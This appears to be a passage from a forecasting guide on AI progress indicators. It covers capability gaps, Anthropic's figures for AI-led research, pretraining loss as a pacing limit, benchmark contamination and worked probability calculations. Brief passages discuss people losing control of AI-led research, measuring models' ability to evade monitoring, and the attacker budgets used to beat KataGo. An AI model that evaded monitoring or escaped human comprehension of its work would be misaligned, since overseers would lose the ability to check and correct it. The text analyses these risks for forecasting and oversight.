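|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor across skills | Sometimes | No | No | A developer trains for the one test that was holding the score down |
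| Closing time | Yes | No | Only for obscure tests | One popular test falls quickly |
| Integration gap | Yes | Two rounds in autumn 2026 | Yes, if people grade by hand | Testers switch to easier jobs |
| Marginal human contribution | Yes | No | Yes | Experimenters recruit weak partners for the AI |
| People's share of the budget | No | No | Yes | A company buys chips for a larger training run |
| Worst-case performance | Sometimes | No | No | Attackers run out of time or money |
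| Head-to-head strategic results | Barely | Forecasting only | Yes | The AI wins a short contest by luck |
| AI research without human steering | Yes | Since September 2026 | No | AI makes easy tasks cheap, so there are more of them |

Nobody regularly publishes most of these indicators, and the readings for GPT-5, GPT-4 and KataGo are for systems far behind the current best.

Forecasters who track how long a capability gap takes to close have to define "closed" beforehand, as METR's test-design task shows. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Yet METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. The gap is closing within about a year if "closed" means passing METR's bar, but it is still large if "closed" means designing tests that staff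 find useful.

The choice of which gaps to track also matters. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to an Anthropic text reposted by 53AI, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. A computer can check whether the numbers match, so this is another example of a gap closing quickly for a checkable skill. It provides little evidence about how quickly gaps close for skills that are harder to check.

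The budget share is hard to fake because it involves real money, but it tends to change late. Morris and colleagues suggest that AI systems whose abilities are even across tasks may have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people, after which employers may replace people quickly. A forecaster who waited for budgets to change could therefore get very little warning.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking computing's share of AI research spending, and notes that someone still has to calculate and report it. This share can also rise when researchers matter as much as before. For example, if an AI company spends $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on computing, doubling its spending on computing raises computing's share from 75% to 86%.

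Measuring the marginal human contribution requires an experiment in which the AI works alone. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. They warn that recruiting experts is expensive and that differences between people make results hard to compare from year to year. METR's pilot, in which people used either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to speed up a training program, already has most of what is needed. If METR also gave Fable 5 the task alone, the human contribution would be the difference between its result and that of people using Fable 5.

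Worst-case results depend on how hard the attackers tried, so they should be reported with the attackers' budget. If 50 randomly chosen attacks on a system all fail, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. But real opponents don't choose attacks at random, and once they find a weakness, they can use it every time. A sensible standard would give each new attacker computation equal to a fixed percentage of what was used to train the system. About 5% was more than enough to beat KataGo.

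### How much AI research does AI do?

The ability to do AI research is the indicator that deserves the closest attention, because a system that could do this research alone might repair its other weaknesses. It is also the indicator for which outsiders depend most on what companies choose to publish.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of four kinds: experiments, staff surveys, operating records and company-wide figures. They think the metrics work best together. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work, the combination is more worrying than either change alone. The most useful measure of human steering may be a list of actions that AI systems are allowed to take without a person's approval. A company can't easily exaggerate such a list, although it would include permissions that nobody uses.

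In September, Anthropic published its own estimates of AI's role in its research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

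Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous. Two readings can't establish a trend. A straight line through them reaches 50% in about February 2027, while an S-shaped curve would have reached it in October 2026. The next reading should show which fits better.

The share of tasks that AI leads could also rise without AI doing anything harder. Suppose AI leads 10 of a laboratory's 100 tasks. Cheap AI then makes another 50 small experiments worth running, and AI leads all of them. Its share rises from 10% to 40%, but people still lead the same 90 tasks.

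Supervision may also mean less than it seems to. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve AI's work without understanding it, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help, much as a student defends a thesis. Forecasters should track the pass rate alongside Anthropic's figure. If it fell while the official level stayed at "AI leads", people would be losing control of the research without the index showing it.

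According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which publishes similar metrics, has proposed a level at which the numbers would trigger limits. Anthropic does have an early-warning threshold for how much AI accelerates its research, but a yes-or-no answer about whether it has been crossed leaves out how close the estimate is to the threshold and how uncertain it is. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models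 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Forecasters should therefore ask for the estimate and its margin of error.

### A map of what AI still can't do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, interviewed experts about what prevents AI from automating most mental work and listed signs that each obstacle was being overcome. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarises six of the eight limitations in the full study. The last column compares them with evidence from 2025 and 2026.

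| Limitation | Sign of progress | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check | Wins in contests with human judges, such as essay prizes | METR found no AI-designed test useful |
| Long tasks | Longer time horizons, in software and elsewhere | At least 16 hours on software tasks |
| Messy surroundings | Success in field trials, such as running a small shop | Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of office projects with thousands of messages |
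| Reliability | Fewer errors in long chains of reasoning, and fewer invented facts | Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4% on professional tasks but passed 45.9% |
| Learning on the job | Models that update themselves outside the laboratory | GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for storing memories |
| Original insight | AI-written papers in leading journals | A Navier–Stokes proof, but two rejected research papers |

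AISI's list is a good source of capability gaps for forecasters who want to track how long gaps take to close, because AISI identifies weaknesses while they are still open and specifies what would count as evidence against each. The list includes field trials, which are harder to train for than benchmarks. In one trial, Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine business, which made no profit.

AISI's forecast for long software tasks has quickly become outdated. It extrapolated from time horizons that doubled every seven months, and expected models to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from a 16-hour time horizon. Counting from May 2026, models would reach that length by spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or by mid-2027 at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports.

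The map is also incomplete as a guide to strategic advantage, because none of its six limitations concerns an opponent. A system could overcome all six and still have a weakness like KataGo's. AISI mostly interviewed experts who believe that larger language models will be enough, and people who expect a different kind of AI to be necessary might have named other obstacles.

### Can one number track general ability?

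In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure called *pretraining loss* for the company's models since GPT-3.5. A language model first learns by predicting text. At each point it gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of ¼ would have a loss of 1.39. Researchers often report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. This model's perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

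Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and pass each one only when they understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But loss doesn't measure the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning.

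oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet they are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

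Kaplan's other objections are to using loss as a limit. Developers could change the figure by altering the training or the format of the test, and a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also calls perplexity easy to game, since a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one word in 200 contains a Z, and avoiding Z adds 20 to the model's loss on each such word. The average loss rises by 0.1, though the model is almost as useful as before.

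Anthropic wants to combine several measures instead, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems right for forecasting too. A sharp fall in loss is an early sign that stronger models are coming. Lorica (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026) notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But loss is an average over text, so it can't show whether a model's weakest skill has improved or whether the model can finish a job. A forecaster who sees loss fall sharply should check the other indicators sooner, and change the forecast only if those change too.

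### Three ways to misread a score

**Training on the test.** Chan and colleagues warn that many evaluations come from public code, contests and papers, which may end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 50% of the problems it hasn't seen and 95% of those it has. If 30% of a benchmark has leaked into the training data, the model will score 63.5% instead of 50%. Leaks probably affected the two newer models in Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method. Testers can check for leaks by writing new questions of equal difficulty and seeing whether the score falls.

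GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup than with the standard one. A forecaster who compares last year's score from the standard setup with this year's from an adapted one could mistake a change in software for progress by the model.

Indicators can miss the strongest models because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. Those observations date from 23 September, but METR published them 47 days later, on 9 November. If time horizons double every four months, a time-horizon estimate that old is about a quarter too low.

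Forecasters who track only public models can also miss a change of pace. METR's data on internal models indicate that recent growth in Anthropic's index is about 1.9 times the earlier rate, up from a previous estimate of about 1.7. The data rule out the possibility that there was one jump, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise no acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that this is what happened.

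Outsiders still have to take much of the case on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR's estimate of the acceleration also falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

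### Popular indicators that deserve little weight

A record in a single subject, such as a mathematics benchmark, usually makes news but should barely change a forecast of when skills will combine. It improves a skill that was already strong, which changes the result very little when a task is limited by the weakest skill. Developers also choose which records to pursue and announce. However, a record in a skill that could do great damage alone or help an AI gain other skills, such as hacking or AI research, deserves attention even if the AI's other skills haven't improved.

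The amount of code that AI writes is another poor guide. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains why in a post giving his own view. If coding takes half of a project's time, then by Amdahl's law even instant coding would only double the number of finished projects and the amount of code they need. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the new code goes into work that nobody thought worth doing before. Engineers can test more ideas, but they may not find good ones more often.

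Counts of AI agents have the same fault. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作* that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August. That number measures how much computing the company buys, and agents that run on the same model share its gaps.

General capability indexes deserve more weight than any of these, but the size of a change in them is hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount, as one degree Celsius does for warming. METR's figure of 1.9 depends on the assumption that a point near the top of Anthropic's index represents as much progress as a point lower down. If a point near the top represented only half as much, the acceleration would disappear. The share of whole jobs that a system completes avoids part of this problem, because a finished job has value to someone whatever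 scale the testers use.

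## How can the indicators be turned into a probability?

To turn an indicator reading, such as the share of jobs an AI system passes, into a probability, a forecaster has to choose a specific outcome, list the ways it could come about and estimate how likely each is. The worked forecast here does this for one question. Its inputs are all illustrative, so the answer shows how the method works and is not an estimate of what will happen.

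### The outcome, the routes and the skills

The question is again whether an AI system that exists at the end of 2030 will clearly beat leading human organisations in at least eight of ten kinds of contest, and at least match them in the rest, if someone stages the contests. The rules are the same except that a team of up to 20 people may work with the system and choose its strategy, because one of the three routes to an advantage depends on such a team.

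| Route | Skills the AI system needs (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Self-repair: it trains away its own weaknesses | Choosing research questions, designing experiments, running them, judging the results, training skills with slow feedback |
| Purchase: it earns money and buys what it lacks | Forecasting, noticing a missing skill, hiring, bargaining, checking other people's work |
| Partnership: its human team fills the gaps | Persuasion, planning, finishing long tasks, defending its computers, explaining its work to the team |

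The forecast needs a probability that each skill will reach the required level in time, which can be roughly estimated from records of how long gaps take to close. Suppose half of the remaining weaknesses like these disappear every three years, a half-life of three years. The chance that a given one disappears in the four years to the end of 2030 is then 1 − 0.5^(4/3), or 60%. The forecast uses 60% for every skill to keep the arithmetic simple. A real forecast would use a shorter half-life for weaknesses in famous, easily checked skills than for those in neglected ones.

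### Why correlation matters

If each of the five skills on a route has a 60% chance of being achieved, the chance of getting all five is about 8% (0.6⁵) when the skills are independent. It is 60% when they arrive together or not at all. The forecaster therefore also has to estimate how strongly the skills depend on one another. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, which counts against full independence, but some skills lag for years while others improve.

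A simple way to allow for this is to imagine two worlds, each with a 50% chance. Each skill has an 83% chance of arriving in time in the fast world and a 37% chance in the slow one, for an average of 60%. Within each world the skills are independent. All five arrive in time 39% of the time in the fast world and 0.7% of the time in the slow one, so the route has a 20% chance overall.

A forecaster can get the same answer without imagining separate worlds by estimating the chance of each skill assuming the earlier ones have arrived. The first skill still has a 60% chance. Its arrival makes the fast world more likely, so the second has a 69% chance, and the next three have 75%, 79% and 81%. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 20% again.

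When there are alternative routes, correlation instead lowers the chance that at least one works. With three routes at 20% each, that chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, if they are independent, but only 20% if they all succeed or all fail together. In the two-world model it is 40%, and it would fall to about 37% if all three routes also shared one of their five skills, such as resisting attack.

### Ways round a missing skill, and delays outside the model

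A system that lacks one skill can sometimes use a tool or another model instead. Hired people and human partners don't count as substitutes here, because the purchase and partnership routes already include them. If substitution works a quarter of the time when exactly one of a route's five skills is missing, the chance that at least one route works rises from 40% to 47%.

Even a system with all the skills may not be able to use them by the deadline. It needs access to accounts, data and people willing to sign contracts with it. Someone has to pay for the chips that train and run it. Governments or developers might also impose a pause that lasts past 2030. If the chances of avoiding these three obstacles are 90%, 90% and 80%, the chance of avoiding all of them is about 65%, and the forecast falls to 30%.

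| Stage of the forecast | Fast world | Slow world | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill arrives | 83% | 37% | 60% |
| All five skills on one route arrive | 39% | 0.7% | 20% |
| At least one of three routes works | 78% | 2% | 40% |
| With ways round one missing skill | 87% | 6% | 47% |
| After outside delays | 56% | 4% | 30% |

The obstacles may also be correlated with progress, since governments have more reason to impose a pause if AI is advancing quickly. If the system avoided all the obstacles 60% of the time in the fast world and 70% in the slow one, the final figure would be 28%.

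Nearly all of the 30% forecast comes from the fast world. Raising the chance of that world from 50% to 70% would raise the forecast to 41%, so evidence about whether skills are advancing together is more useful than news about any single skill.

The next table repeats the whole calculation, including ways round a missing skill and outside delays, under the extreme assumptions.

| Skills on the same route | The three routes | Final forecast |
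|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 24% |
| Independent | Stand or fall together | 9% |
| Arrive together | Independent | 61% |
| Arrive together | Stand or fall together | 39% |

Assuming independence both within and between routes causes surprisingly little error, because it understates the probability of each route but overstates how much having several routes raises the total, and these errors partly cancel. The largest errors come from accounting for correlation within routes but not between them, or the reverse.

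### Updating on a new reading

Suppose that by the end of 2027 a model passes a quarter of a fixed set of Epoch AI's own tasks outright, up from none. Bayes' rule gives the new forecast in terms of odds, meaning the chance of yes divided by the chance of no:

new odds = old odds × P(reading | yes) / P(reading | no)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose this reading has a 60% chance of appearing if the answer will eventually be yes and a 20% chance if it will be no. The ratio is then 3, so the old odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, become new odds of 1.29, which is a probability of 56%. If the deadline passes without such a reading, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and the forecast falls from 30% to 18%.

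Before the reading, the forecast has a 32% chance of rising to 56% and a 68% chance of falling to 18%, for a weighted average of 30%. This average is a useful check, because forecasters who know which way their next revision will go should have made it already.

Both likelihoods are conditional forecasts, which are hard to score because the condition often never comes true. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of several hypothetical scenarios. AI forecasters could answer such questions cheaply, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the abilities they have yet to demonstrate.

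A second reading should count at its full likelihood ratio only if it is independent of the first. Two independent readings, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the forecast from 30% to 79%. If both moved because of the same new model, the second may add almost nothing, and the forecast should stay near 56%. For example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists four reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Three of them concern METR's time horizons, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

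The same group made a much larger revision in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which had less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. The group forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. All the forecasters now expect one in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

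A result to which a model assigned only a 4% chance is strong evidence against the model, provided the result is right. If a rival model had assigned it a 60% chance, the likelihood ratio in favour of the rival would be 60/4, or 15. But if METR's method had a 20% chance of producing such a figure when the true one was much lower, the probability of seeing that figure would be 68% under the rival and 23% under the original model, and the ratio would fall to about 3.

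*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues cite several simple extrapolations that reach the milestone between 2027 and mid-2028. Many of these start from data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

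Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents were early in their careers. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
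|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

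The benchmark forecasts were good except on hacking, where the median was 20 points too low. The two forecasts of real-world effects were much worse. Revenue was nearly twice what was forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what was forecast. The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure, but that explains only part of the error. Even from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion, the tripling that some respondents expected would have brought revenue to only $19 billion.

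Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue and 73% for public concern, so these respondents were too confident about the two real-world effects.

Other forecasters did worse on benchmarks too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

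In August 2025 Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. The error was even larger for unsolved problems. In December 2024 over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, some 28 years later than it did.

Revenue again grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two had reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so they underestimated AI's skills without underestimating all of its effects.

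Another panel's predictions began to look slow before its survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked in April and May 2026 how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, but getting there from 3.1 hours takes only 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even if the horizon doubles every seven months.

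These experts also gave 2050 as the median date for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and superforecasters gave 2047. Both dates assume this happens before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. The experts' chance of seeing it by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%. This milestone depends on AI's weakest skills, so the experts' slow forecasts for software don't show that 2050 is too late. Still, the institute has found the same bias before. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which both groups underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

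Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 75%, progress predicted to take 12 months would take 16. OpenAI's revenue, however, exceeded the prediction, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

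The scenario was much less accurate on everyday work. According to Naam, it implied time horizons at an 80% success rate that were more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured inside their own companies. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the companies' horizons look too short, but probably not by a factor of 100.

Bold public predictions have also tended to come too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached verdicts on five predictions by September and counted four as misses, including the predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site chooses the most attention-getting predictions, so its results can't show how accurate forecasters are in general.

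No single correction fits this record, because forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast revenue would grow and how fast AI would improve at skills a computer can check, and overestimated how fast public concern and AI's ability to do everyday work would increase. In the worked forecast, this is a reason to raise the probabilities of the checkable skills and leave the others unchanged. The final figure is 30% if every skill has a 60% chance, 23% at 50% and 38% at 70%, and this range is more informative than any single figure in it.

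### Common mistakes

Treating correlated probabilities as independent can make a forecast too low or too high. A forecaster who splits a route into ten skills at 60% each and multiplies them gets a 0.6% chance that all ten arrive. One who lists ten routes at 20% each gets an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. Either forecaster can reach almost any answer by dividing the problem more finely. Forecasters can remove most of this freedom by estimating each skill on the assumption that the earlier ones have arrived, and each route on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

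**Treating the last missing skill as permanent** gives it a probability of zero, which makes the whole route impossible unless there is a way to do without that skill. Even a weakness with a half-life of 12 years has a 21% chance of disappearing within four years. The opposite error is to assume that every gap will close as fast as the one on ARC-AGI-3. A half-life of one year gives a 94% chance over the same four years, which is too high for most neglected skills.

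A high score on one kind of task can be mistaken for general ability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents succeeded at 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. Someone who saw only the first figure would badly misjudge how the agents performed on the coding tasks.

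The worked forecast shows how much a peak should raise a route's probability. If one of the route's five skills becomes certain and the chances of the others don't change, the route's chance rises from 20% to 25%. If the skill's arrival is also evidence for the fast world, the chance rises to 33%. When developers trained directly for the skill, as they did with mathematics, the right figure is probably closer to 25%.
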